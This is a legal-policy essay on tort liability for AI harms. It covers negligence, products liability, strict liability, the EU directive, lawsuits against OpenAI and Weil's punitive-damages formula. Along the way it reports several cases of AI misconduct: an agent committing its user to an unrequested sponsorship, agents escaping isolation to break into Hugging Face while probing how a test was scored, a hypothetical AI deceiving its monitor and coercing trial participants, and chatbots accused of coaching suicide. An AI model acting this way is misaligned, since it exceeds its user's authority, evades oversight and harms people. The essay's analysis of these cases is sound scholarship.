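AI agents give developers another way to contest causation. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, it agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship he had not asked for, costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000). The agent's developer could not have predicted that particular deal. If neither the man nor the developer could foresee the harm, each might argue that responsibility stops with the software, which no one can sue.

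The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It bars any defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from using the defense that the system "autonomously caused the harm." Labor unions supported the bill, while the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*.

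Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as reproduced by Public.law, defendants may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else was at fault. A developer can't defend itself by telling a jury that the agent acted alone, but it can argue that no careful company would have foreseen what the agent did. The statute's effect will depend on how broadly judges define the harm that had to be foreseeable. Few people could have foreseen the exact route an agent took into a hospital's records system, but many could foresee that a hacking agent might attack the wrong target. Negligence law usually requires only that the general kind of harm be foreseeable, which favors the hospital.

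Yao accepts that developers can foresee such failures in general, but thinks the harder question is how to divide fault between developer and user, which the California statute doesn't answer. He would have courts read the log of the interaction to find where the agent went beyond the task the user had authorized. For the Davos agent, that point came when it committed its user to a large payment without asking.

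### Products liability

Products liability could let the hospital recover without proving that the developer was careless, but only if an AI model is a product. The Restatement's definition centers on tangible personal property, which software isn't. American attempts to pass general liability statutes for software makers have mostly failed, according to Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, but no general law exempts software either.

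Judges disagree about whether software is a product. In 2023 a federal judge in California treated some features of social media platforms as products, while a California state judge in a similar case ruled that the platforms weren't products but let the negligence claims go ahead. In 2025 a Missouri appeals court decided that Lyft's ride-hailing app was a product, and a federal judge in Florida treated a chatbot as one in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, one of the first suits over a chatbot's effect on a user. Developers also argue that a chatbot's output is speech.

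If a model is a product, the hospital would probably claim a design defect, because the agent worked as designed and the fault lay in the design. Many states use a risk-utility test, which compares the design with a reasonable alternative the seller could have adopted. For example, a different version of the agent might check every target against the client list before connecting. If the check added $2 to the cost of each job and cut the chance of a $10 million break-in from three in a million to one in a million, it would prevent $20 of expected harm per job, and the original design would be defective. But if the check also blocked enough legitimate work to cost customers $30 a job, the original design would pass.

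This comparison resembles the Hand test, and the hospital's expert would still have to show that the alternative was feasible when the developer sold the agent. Feasibility is easier to show for an added filter or permission check than for a change in training, because nobody can be certain how a model would have behaved if it had been trained differently. California law is more favorable to plaintiffs. Once they show that the design caused the injury, the seller has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Courts there and in some other states may also find a defect when a product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

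An article in Lawfare objects that products liability concentrates on unsafe features and lets the engineers who built them distance themselves from the harm. Ramakrishnan's main objection is that products liability applies to sellers and distributors, so it would not reach a developer that carelessly let a thief steal a model, or one whose unreleased model caused harm during internal use. It may also miss models that developers give away.

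### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

Under the Restatement (Third), a court may extend the strict liability that covers blasting to another activity if that activity is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

Weil argues that training and deploying frontier models meets this test, because serious risk remains after a developer has done everything a careful company would do. Strict liability would shift that remaining risk from the public, which bears it under negligence, to the developer, who can decide to wait until better safeguards exist.

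After the hospital's developer installs the monitoring system, a 1 percent yearly chance of a $10 million break-in remains, so the expected harm is $100,000 a year. Suppose the developer makes $60,000 a year from the agent after paying for monitoring. Under negligence, it keeps selling the agent because it has been careful and owes nothing for the remaining risk. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $100,000 a year, so it withdraws the agent. Society is then $40,000 a year better off, if nobody else benefits from the agent.

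Ramakrishnan objects that other people often do benefit. Suppose the agent also prevents $200,000 of fraud a year against customers of the firms it tests, and the developer can't charge those customers for it. Withdrawing the agent would then cost society $160,000 a year. He thinks this problem is especially severe for general-purpose models because their uses, and so their benefits to outsiders, are so varied. Strict liability would also affect individual answers. A developer that had to pay whenever someone used dosage information to harm themselves would make its model refuse many harmless questions about medicines.

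Weil replies that governments should subsidize the benefits, through grants or tax credits, and leave developers to pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy wouldn't change a developer's reason to block a particular risky answer, and that legislatures are unlikely to create one precise enough to do so. His argument is strong for everyday features such as medical advice, but weaker for the ability to design new pathogens, where strangers have much to lose and little to gain. Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous capabilities would avoid much of the problem, but Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could define them. A model that carries out a whole cyberattack would presumably qualify, but he sees no obvious way to classify one that only finds flaws in complicated code.

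Judges also have reasons under existing doctrine to refuse. They have generally declined to impose this kind of liability on sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to users. In a 1985 case against a gun maker, Oregon's supreme court held that the danger must come from the activity itself, not from someone's misuse of the product. The common-usage condition is another obstacle. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, but the Restatement's drafters thought an activity could be common even if only one company carried it on, as with the wires that bring electricity to most buildings in a town. A developer with hundreds of millions of users would argue that its activity is common for the same reason. Weil's theory therefore fits a developer's own experiments better than its sales to the public.

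### The Hugging Face break-in as a lawsuit

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. Ramakrishnan uses the intrusion as an example of the risk from models that companies run internally, but cites no lawsuit over it. The claim discussed below is hypothetical.

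Hugging Face would be the natural plaintiff, and negligence would be its best theory. The case would be simpler than the Ohio hospital's because OpenAI chose the task and ran the agents itself, with no customer or criminal in between. OpenAI would struggle to argue that the hacking was unforeseeable, since it was testing the agents' ability to hack. If California law applied, OpenAI couldn't defend itself by saying that the agents had acted on their own. The parties would fight over breach, meaning whether tighter isolation would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. The federal rules of evidence would generally bar Hugging Face from using safeguards that OpenAI added afterward to prove earlier carelessness. OpenAI could argue that weak security at Hugging Face contributed to the break-in. If a jury agreed and put 20 percent of the fault on Hugging Face, a $5 million award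 would usually fall to $4 million.

Hugging Face's claim could fail because of the kind of loss it suffered. The company would probably ask for the cost of investigating the intrusion, replacing compromised systems and reassuring customers. Much of that is financial loss, so its lawyers, like the hospital's, would have to tie it to property damage. A customer whose private files the agents had copied could also sue, but would have to prove a loss of its own. An insurer that had paid for Hugging Face's losses could usually sue in the company's place.

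Other theories fit less well. Products liability wouldn't apply because the model was unreleased and the incident arose from OpenAI's own testing. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets some hacking victims sue for financial losses, but it requires intentional access, and OpenAI apparently didn't intend the break-in. The act also rules out claims for negligent software design. Strict liability suits the conduct better, since few companies run hundreds of hacking agents at once, but the Restatement limits that rule to physical harm, meaning injury to people or tangible property.

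### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has settled by statute whether software is a product, a question that divides American judges. Its revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, expressly defines software as a product and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, and member states have until that date to write its rules into national law. A companion proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have covered fault-based claims, but Tran (2026) notes in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that the EU never adopted it.

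Under the directive, an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the developer was careless. Judges can order the company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A criminal's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim if a defect also contributed to the harm, so a European developer couldn't shift 90 percent of the loss to a hacker who can't be found.

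The directive would not have helped the Ohio hospital or Hugging Face, even in Europe. Only individuals can claim compensation under it, for death, injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and damage to property or data that they don't use for professional purposes. It does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Manufacturers can also defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed that defense. That defense could matter a great deal to frontier developers, whose newest models often behave in ways that nobody predicted.

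## What have lawsuits against AI companies changed so far?

Most of the lawsuits filed over AI injuries concern chatbots, and most of them name OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The suits against OpenAI blame its chatbot for suicides, delusions and shootings. None had reached a jury verdict by early December 2026, but juries had decided two comparable cases against social media companies.

### Raine and the suits that followed

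Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025. Their son Adam had killed himself that spring at the age of 16, and they alleged that ChatGPT had coached him. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind against OpenAI, although the mother in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* had sued another chatbot maker the previous fall. The Raines' *First Amended Complaint* brings claims for strict products liability and negligence, alleging a defective design and a failure to warn.

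OpenAI answered in November 2025 that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), it also said he had told the chatbot about suicidal thoughts going back several years. It blamed his misuse of the product as well. These arguments mostly concern causation, which juries usually decide, so they are unlikely to end the case early.

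Seven more suits followed that month, four in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco. Four concern suicides, of people aged 17 to 48, and the other three plaintiffs say ChatGPT fed their delusions. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that all four suicide cases also rely on negligence per se, under which a court presumes carelessness if the defendant broke a law meant to protect people like the victim. The law here is California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide. If the theory succeeds, the families won't need to show what a careful chatbot company would have done, but they will have to prove that OpenAI acted deliberately, which is hard when software produced the words.

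In early 2026 a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate twelve of the ChatGPT suits and froze them until a trial judge took over, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). On December 1, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* (2026) reported that the San Francisco families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. Press coverage of these cases mentions no trial date.

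Plaintiffs kept filing new suits in 2026, and many involved harm to someone other than the user. In Connecticut, a man who had talked at length with ChatGPT killed his mother and then himself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reported that in April a federal judge let a suit over those deaths go ahead alongside a similar one in state court. The judge did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

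Victims of a mass shooting in Canada and their families have also sued OpenAI in federal court in California. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports OpenAI's argument that it shouldn't share a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats. A ruling would be an early test of what a developer owes to strangers. The suits over the Florida State University shooting are at a similar stage, with OpenAI asking a federal court in November to dismiss them.

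October was the busiest month. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, counted thirteen complaints in two days: eight from states, a proposed class action over children's data, and four filed in San Francisco by individuals or families. One of the four is about Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon. Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents his family, says ChatGPT led him into philosophical conversations that persuaded him life was suffering. In another, James Gates alleges that the chatbot helped his wife plan to poison him. Prosecutors charged her with attempted murder but dropped the case for lack of evidence, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The same lack of evidence could make his civil case difficult, although he needs far less proof than the prosecutors did.

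### The state attorneys general

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, filing in a rural circuit court in Highlands County. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, alleges deceptive trade practices, negligence, failure to warn and public nuisance, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Faces Court Bid To Freeze ChatGPT Development*. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as health or safety.

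On October 14 eight more states sued OpenAI, each in its own courts: Arizona in Maricopa County, Arkansas in Faulkner County, Idaho in Ada County, Iowa in Polk County, Kansas in Shawnee County, Montana in Lewis and Clark County, Nebraska in Buffalo County and West Virginia in Mason County. Their main claim is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Bernard and Hendrix found that the complaints contain long identical passages because the states share the same lawyers. The plaintiffs' strategy is therefore largely the same in each case, though the judges are independent of one another.

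These suits are only partly tort suits. A state that sues over deceptive advertising usually has to show that the company misled the public, so it can avoid the question the Raines face of whether ChatGPT caused a particular death. States also don't need to find a victim willing to spend years in litigation. By early December the eight cases were less than two months old and had produced no reported ruling on OpenAI's liability.

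### No catastrophe on the docket

None of these suits is about a catastrophe that has already happened. The private plaintiffs seek compensation for deaths and injuries to particular people. Even the mass shootings are far smaller than the disasters that worry supporters of AI safety rules. A few plaintiffs have instead asked courts to prevent a catastrophe.

On September 28 Florida asked its judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and third-party approval. In the motion, quoted in WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), Florida claims that OpenAI's leaders had asked the government "to tie them to the mast." The eight other states want an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values.

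Four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, went further on November 12. CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* reported that they sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, seeking an order that bars all five companies from further developing their most advanced models. They allege public nuisance and violations of California's law against unfair business practices, and much of their evidence comes from the companies' executives. In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance that AI development would lead to disastrous outcomes at 25 percent.

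A 25 percent chance would probably not make harm "likely" under the federal test for a preliminary injunction. California's courts use a more flexible test, which weighs the harm to each side, so the nonprofits have a better chance there. They still have to persuade a judge to halt an industry because of harm that is mostly in the future.

If the nonprofits won, a single judge would control five developers, with no statute defining that power. In Florida, a judge in one county would decide what outside approval OpenAI needed before building a model, which is close to a licensing system. Both requests should make people uneasy if they favor courts because courts disperse power. Juries would offer little protection, since judges decide requests for injunctions, and California's supreme court held in 2020 that judges also decide claims under the state's unfair-practices law.

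### Which product changes came from lawsuits?

OpenAI changed ChatGPT several times after the Raines sued. It published a post about its safeguards on the day they filed and launched parental controls about a month later. Parents can now receive an alert if a child discusses self-harm. Based on this timing, *Raine* is the suit most likely to have changed a frontier developer's product.

The only evidence so far that the Raines' lawsuit changed OpenAI's behavior is timing. Hindustan Times links OpenAI's new safeguards to a series of reports about delusions and suicides. The Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into chatbots and children in September 2025, after the Raines sued but before the parental controls appeared. The suit's effect is hard to separate from the publicity it created, because the complaint showed reporters and officials Adam's conversations. The effect could fade as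 such suits become routine if OpenAI was responding to the publicity, but it should grow with the number of plaintiffs if OpenAI acted because it expected to pay damages.

The evidence that a lawsuit influenced a company is a little stronger for Character.AI, the defendant in *Garcia*. It stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025, six months after a judge let most of the family's claims proceed. But it announced the change one day after two senators introduced a bill to keep minors off such services. OpenAI has not made a similar change, and Florida is asking the court to make it stop offering ChatGPT to minors in the state.

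Lawsuits may have hastened the retirement of GPT-4o, the model at issue in many of them, but OpenAI was replacing it anyway. OpenAI withdrew an especially flattering update to the model in spring 2025, months before the first suit, as Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026) notes. It removed the model itself when it launched GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, nineteen days before the Raines sued, but restored it for paying customers after they complained. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from the consumer app on February 13, 2026, when about a dozen suits were pending.

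OpenAI has also changed course without being sued. In February 2026 it agreed to new policies on working with Canadian police, after Canadian regulators demanded changes because it had failed to report threats before a mass shooting, according to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*. In September it paused training of its most capable models three days before Florida asked a judge to restrict development. The suits have not kept it out of sensitive subjects. In January 2026, five months after *Raine* began, it launched ChatGPT Health, a space for medical questions.

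### Slow trials and one fast order

GPT-4o was part of ChatGPT for 21 months, from May 2024 to February 2026. The median federal case takes 30.7 months to go from filing to trial. At that pace, a suit filed on the day of GPT-4o's release would have reached trial after OpenAI withdrew the model. The Raines had sued less than six months before the withdrawal. More than nine months after it, the San Francisco cases were still undecided.

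Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy, died on February 12, 2026, one day before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Her parents sued after the withdrawal, alleging that GPT-4o had drawn up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure medicine. OpenAI's spokesman responded that she had used a model since discontinued, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

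Discontinuing a model doesn't cancel the damages, so OpenAI still has a financial reason to be careful with the next one. Delay does more to weaken a court's power to order a repair and a verdict's value as guidance, because the next model may fail in a different way. The Wans' lawyers have found a way around part of this problem by pointing to OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, which treats the refusal to reproduce copyrighted text as a firm limit but lets users override its guidance on medical advice. Because the rulebook can outlast any one model, a verdict against that choice could affect whatever OpenAI is selling when the jury decides.

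Courts can also act within days. On April 9, 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to stalk her. According to her complaint, the chatbot fed his delusions and produced false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family and colleagues. Four days later, Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until May 6 and to hand over the chat logs by April 17, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). In an ordinary suit, the plaintiff might wait months for such records.

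The order required little of OpenAI, which had already voluntarily suspended the account on April 8. But the woman had good reason to want it. She alleges that OpenAI's automated system shut down the account in August 2025 for suspected mass-casualty weapons activity, and that a human reviewer restored it the next day. The order barred OpenAI from restoring the account while it was in force.

The judge could move quickly because the woman faced a specific danger from one person and wanted one account closed. Florida's request would stop work on new models for every OpenAI customer worldwide. Six weeks after the state filed it, the court had still not ruled on it, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Emergency orders are therefore useful against a known abuser but much less certain to restrain a developer's research.

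### What juries did with social media

Social media companies have faced claims about harmful design for longer than AI companies have, and their first trials are the closest evidence of how jurors treat such claims. In 2023 a young California woman, identified in court papers as K.G.M., sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap, saying the platforms had addicted her as a child and worsened her depression. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial began in January 2026.

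Section 230 of the federal Communications Decency Act generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The jurors therefore had to ignore the posts and videos K.G.M. had seen and judge features such as endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications, as Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* explains. She didn't have to prove that these features were the only cause of her illness, only that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in it.

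In March, the jury found Meta and YouTube liable after deliberating for more than 40 hours over nine days. It awarded $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, after finding that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression or fraud." The jury assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta and 30 percent to YouTube, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. The verdict wasn't unanimous, which California allows in civil cases.

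Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July and Google said it would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Lawyers were meanwhile preparing the next round of test trials. A $6 million award is trivial for companies of this size, but thousands of people have brought similar claims, and a thousand awards of that size would total $6 billion.

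Meta's defense was much like OpenAI's in *Raine*. Meta argued that K.G.M.'s troubles came from a turbulent home life and that none of her therapists had blamed social media. The jury heard the evidence about her home life and still held the company responsible. Another jury could accept the same argument from OpenAI, especially since a suicide case concerns one final act rather than years of use. But a plaintiff's earlier illness evidently doesn't guarantee the company a win.

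The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay the state $375 million in civil penalties for breaking state laws that protect children, after about a day of deliberation. Meta said it would appeal, and press reports mention no post-trial ruling in the case. Civil penalties generally depend on how often a company broke the law, not on what each victim lost, which helps explain why this award was more than sixty times K.G.M.'s. The eight states suing OpenAI also want penalties, and Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the states' claims resemble those that Meta settled with state attorneys general in August 2026.

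Jurors in chatbot cases will see different evidence. ChatGPT writes its own answers, so OpenAI has a weaker claim than Meta to the protection Section 230 gives for other people's posts. The jurors in *Raine* could read Adam's conversations with ChatGPT unless a judge excludes them on other grounds. Those conversations include passages the family calls coaching and, according to OpenAI, more than 100 occasions on which the chatbot told Adam to get help.

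## Can punitive damages make companies pay for catastrophes that have not happened?

The Los Angeles jury that found against Meta and YouTube added $3 million in punitive damages for harm the companies had already done. Gabriel Weil wants juries to also make a developer pay for a catastrophe it risked but did not cause.

Compensation can't deter the largest harms because nobody could collect it. If an AI system killed a million people, Weil writes, the award would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Past that point, the developer loses nothing more if another million people die, and if everyone dies, nobody is left to sue. Weil calls risks of this size uninsurable. He told Daniel Filan on an AI safety podcast that the largest liability policies cover around $10 billion. That would cover about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each, roughly the value federal agencies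 place on a life.

Weil would make a developer pay for the uninsurable risk its system creates when that system causes a smaller harm that a court can handle. He calls the smaller harm a warning shot if it could easily have been far worse.

### The one-over-probability rule

The proposal builds on a rule that Steven Shavell and A. Mitchell Polinsky, an economist at Stanford, set out in 1998. Suppose an AI agent steals $1,000 from each of many people, and only one victim in four traces the theft and wins in court. If courts award only compensation, the developer pays an average of $250 per theft. Polinsky and Shavell would set total damages by dividing the harm by the chance that the wrongdoer has to pay. Each successful victim would collect $4,000, of which $3,000 is punitive, and the developer would pay an average of $1,000 per theft, the same as the harm.

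The rule fails for human extinction because it divides by the chance that the developer has to pay, which is zero. Weil therefore proposes charging the developer in the warning-shot case instead. The jury would estimate the probability of the catastrophe, multiply it by the loss the catastrophe would cause, and add the result to the award.

Judges haven't adopted even the simpler rule, and Weil told Filan that he doesn't expect them to. He suspects that many judges see punitive damages as a way to express society's disapproval. On that view, it seems wrong to punish a company that was merely careless, or not careless at all.

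### Weil's formula

Weil illustrates the idea with an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and it deceives a weaker but more trusted AI system assigned to monitor it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury decides that releasing this system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive a $20 million share of that as punitive damages, on top of the $100,000.

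In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives the general formula for one plaintiff's punitive award, S:

S = N × (CP / CT) × (EP / EA)

N is the expected cost of the uninsurable outcomes, as a reasonable person would have estimated it when the developer trained or released the system. CP is the plaintiff's compensation, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the system, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share of that harm. EP and EA are elasticities, which measure how far precautions against the small harm also reduce the large one. EP is for the plaintiff's injury, and EA is the average for all compensable injuries.

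Suppose the agent that broke into the Ohio hospital also carried a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing 10 million people, for example by attacking power grids. Weil suggests that evaluators could reach such a figure by multiplying the chance that the model is capable of the attack, say 1 in 100, by the chance that a capable model would carry it out, say 1 in 1,000. Repeating this for every route to catastrophe they could think of would give a minimum for N, since they might miss some.

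At $10 million a life, the deaths would cost $100 trillion, so N is $1 billion. The developer pays that amount in punitive damages whether the agent broke into one hospital or 20. If the hospital is the only victim, it receives the whole $1 billion, which is 100 times its $10 million in compensation. If 20 hospitals each lost $10 million, each would receive $50 million, or five times its compensation.

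Elasticity matters when the victims suffered different kinds of harm. If limits on the agent's network access halve both the expected loss from break-ins and the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity is 1. If they halve the expected loss but reduce the risk of catastrophe by only 10 percent, it is 0.2. Suppose the agent also sent clients faulty security reports that cost them $10 million, and that the elasticity is 0.2 for preventing those errors and 1 for preventing break-ins. The average is 0.6. The hospital would then receive about $833 million and the clients about $167 million, because preventing break-ins reduces the risk of catastrophe more.

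One billion dollars is too little if the break-in was unlikely. If its chance was 1 in 10, a developer that pays $1 billion only after a break-in expects to pay $100 million for a risk that costs other people $1 billion. Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning would multiply the award by ten, to $10 billion. Weil suggests estimating CT from the harm the system has actually done, but he defines it as the harm the developer should have expected. The expected compensable harm here was only $1 million, so his definition, taken literally, also gives $10 billion. The award would then be 1,000 times the hospital's compensation.

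### Malice, caps and the Constitution

Under current law, the hospital would probably receive no punitive damages. Courts require malice or recklessness, which Weil thinks plaintiffs could seldom prove in AI cases. He described recklessness to Filan as conduct that even an ordinary unreasonable person would avoid. Many states also require clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for ordinary damages. The Los Angeles verdict shows that a jury can find malice in the way a company designed its software. But it would be hard to call a developer reckless if it took every known precaution and still released a model with a small chance of disaster. Weil wants that developer to pay as well.

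State laws are a further barrier. Ohio limits punitive damages in most tort cases to twice the compensation, so the hospital could collect at most $20 million of the $1 billion. Even the $50 million awards in the version with 20 hospitals would exceed the cap. Nebraska doesn't allow punitive damages. California, the developer's home state, has no general cap, so the hospital has a reason to sue there, though a judge might still apply Ohio's limit.

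The U.S. Supreme Court also reviews punitive awards under the Fourteenth Amendment's Due Process Clause, which limits how states may take a person's property. The decision most helpful to Weil is *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993). TXO, an oil company, had tried to cheat Alliance out of royalties with a bogus claim to the drilling rights. The jury awarded $19,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, more than 500 times as much. The Court let the award stand. The lead opinion compared it with the millions that Alliance would have lost if the scheme had worked. It also gave an example very close to a warning shot, in which a man fires a gun into a crowd and breaks only a $10 pair of glasses, and said a jury could reasonably award thousands of dollars.

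Later decisions made such awards harder to defend. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the case of the repainted car, the Court told judges to consider how blameworthy the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm or potential harm to the plaintiff, and what civil penalties the law sets for similar conduct. *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) concerned an insurer that had exposed a customer to financial ruin by refusing to settle claims against him. The Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages on $1 million in compensation and said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be constitutional. It added that when compensation is substantial, the limit may be punitive damages equal to it. The clinical trial participants would receive punitive damages of 200 times their compensation, far above either ratio.

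Utah's supreme court had defended the *State Farm* award partly by reasoning that the company would be punished in only one of every 50,000 cases. This is essentially Polinsky and Shavell's argument. The U.S. Supreme Court answered that it had little to do with the harm to the Campbells. Two years earlier, in *Cooper Industries v. Leatherman*, the Court had said that juries don't normally calculate deterrence so finely.

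*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) is the greatest obstacle. An Oregon jury gave a smoker's widow $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked it to think of other smokers in the state. The Supreme Court held that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people who aren't parties to the case. It also said that judges weighing potential harm may consider only harm to the plaintiff. Almost none of the 10 million people in the hospital's case are parties to it. If they were chosen at random from the roughly 340 million Americans, each American's expected loss from the 1 in 100,000 risk would be about $3.

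Dividing the award among 20 hospitals would bring the multiple down to five, but each hospital would still be collecting for the deaths of strangers. Under *Williams*, a jury may still consider the risk to strangers when it judges how blameworthy the defendant was. The hospital could use the 10 million potential deaths to argue for nine times its compensation, or $90 million, but this is less than a tenth of what the formula requires. The widow eventually kept her award, about 97 times her compensation, but her case doesn't establish that a multiple that high is constitutional, because Oregon's courts upheld the award on a state procedural ground and the Supreme Court let that ruling stand.

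Cristian Trout, an independent researcher who studies AI and insurance, first objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that the proposal is an unprecedented use of punitive damages, which may violate the Due Process Clause and would require a change across all of tort law. Weil agrees that this is a lot to ask of judges, and that they would find it odd to change the rule only for AI. He thinks the effect on other fields would be small, because federal regulation already displaces much of tort law where catastrophic risks exist, as with nuclear power.

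He also argues that a statute would put developers on notice, which might satisfy much of the Court's concern about due process. Notice would address the concern in *Gore* that a company must know in advance what penalty it faces, but it wouldn't address *Williams*. A legislature could do better by setting the penalty itself. In 1919, the Supreme Court upheld a $75 statutory penalty, payable to the passenger, for a 66-cent railroad overcharge, about 114 times the loss. It reasoned that legislators may fit a penalty to the public wrong instead of the private injury. A schedule of penalties for releasing dangerous models would be easier to defend in court than a jury's estimate, but legislators would have to make the estimates themselves.

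### Can a jury price a 1 in 100,000 risk?

Trout expects courts to estimate these risks ad hoc, without using all the available information, and to reach widely varying results. Weil admits that the estimates will be rough. He told Filan that juries already put a price on pain and suffering with little guidance, and that awards only have to follow the risk loosely, provided juries don't consistently set them too high or too low.

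But these errors don't cancel out in dollars. Suppose the true chance of catastrophe is 1 in 100,000, and the correct award is $1 billion. If half of all juries put the chance at 1 in 10,000 and the other half at 1 in a million, both groups are wrong by a factor of ten, and their awards would be $10 billion and $100 million. The average is just over $5 billion, about five times the correct amount. The experts jurors would rely on disagree at least this much about AI catastrophe, so developers might be overcharged even if no jury was biased against them.

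The economist Robin Hanson, who had earlier proposed extra damages for AI accidents that resemble the start of a catastrophe, wanted to limit this discretion with a fixed formula. Jurors would count how many danger signs from a list the accident showed, and the award would rise steeply with the count. Weil objects that many of the signs aren't yes-or-no matters and that giving them equal weight is arbitrary. He would welcome a formula whose inputs jurors could easily estimate, and which a legislature could make binding, but he doesn't think anyone has a good enough one yet.

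Weil's better argument, from the Lawfare exchange, is that a regulator has to make the same estimate before knowing how the system will fail. A jury does know, but it must estimate N as the risk appeared when the developer made its decision. Weil says the jury shouldn't raise the probability of catastrophe merely because the hospital break-in happened. The break-in can still help show what the developer should have known, for example if a routine test would have revealed that the agent tended to go outside its client list. Jurors would find this distinction hard to apply, and the developer's lawyers would appeal whenever jurors seemed to have missed it.

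Trout would instead make developers pay the government a fee before each large training run. Regular surveys of independent experts and the developers would set the amount. The survey results would probably vary less than verdicts, since they combine many estimates. Weil doubts that anyone can tell before release which systems are risky, and he worries that a charge based on a model's size would treat careful and careless developers alike.

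### How developers might respond

Trout also thinks punitive damages would send developers an indirect and noisy signal, so they might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Suppose a developer faces a 50 percent chance of losing a $1 billion claim, and $20 million of extra legal work would reduce that to 40 percent. The legal work would cut its expected liability from $500 million to $400 million without making anyone safer. But the developer would keep four-fifths of its original financial incentive to prevent the break-in.

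A developer could also eliminate the small harms and leave the large danger in place, which Weil admits worries him. It could, for example, block its agent from every hospital network but do nothing about the agent's tendency to attack targets it wasn't given. His formula solves part of this problem. If the developer prevents 19 of the 20 hospital break-ins, the remaining hospital collects the entire $1 billion in punitive damages, so the developer saves none of it. If it prevents all 20, it saves that $1 billion and $200 million in compensation, but the 10 million people are in as much danger as before.

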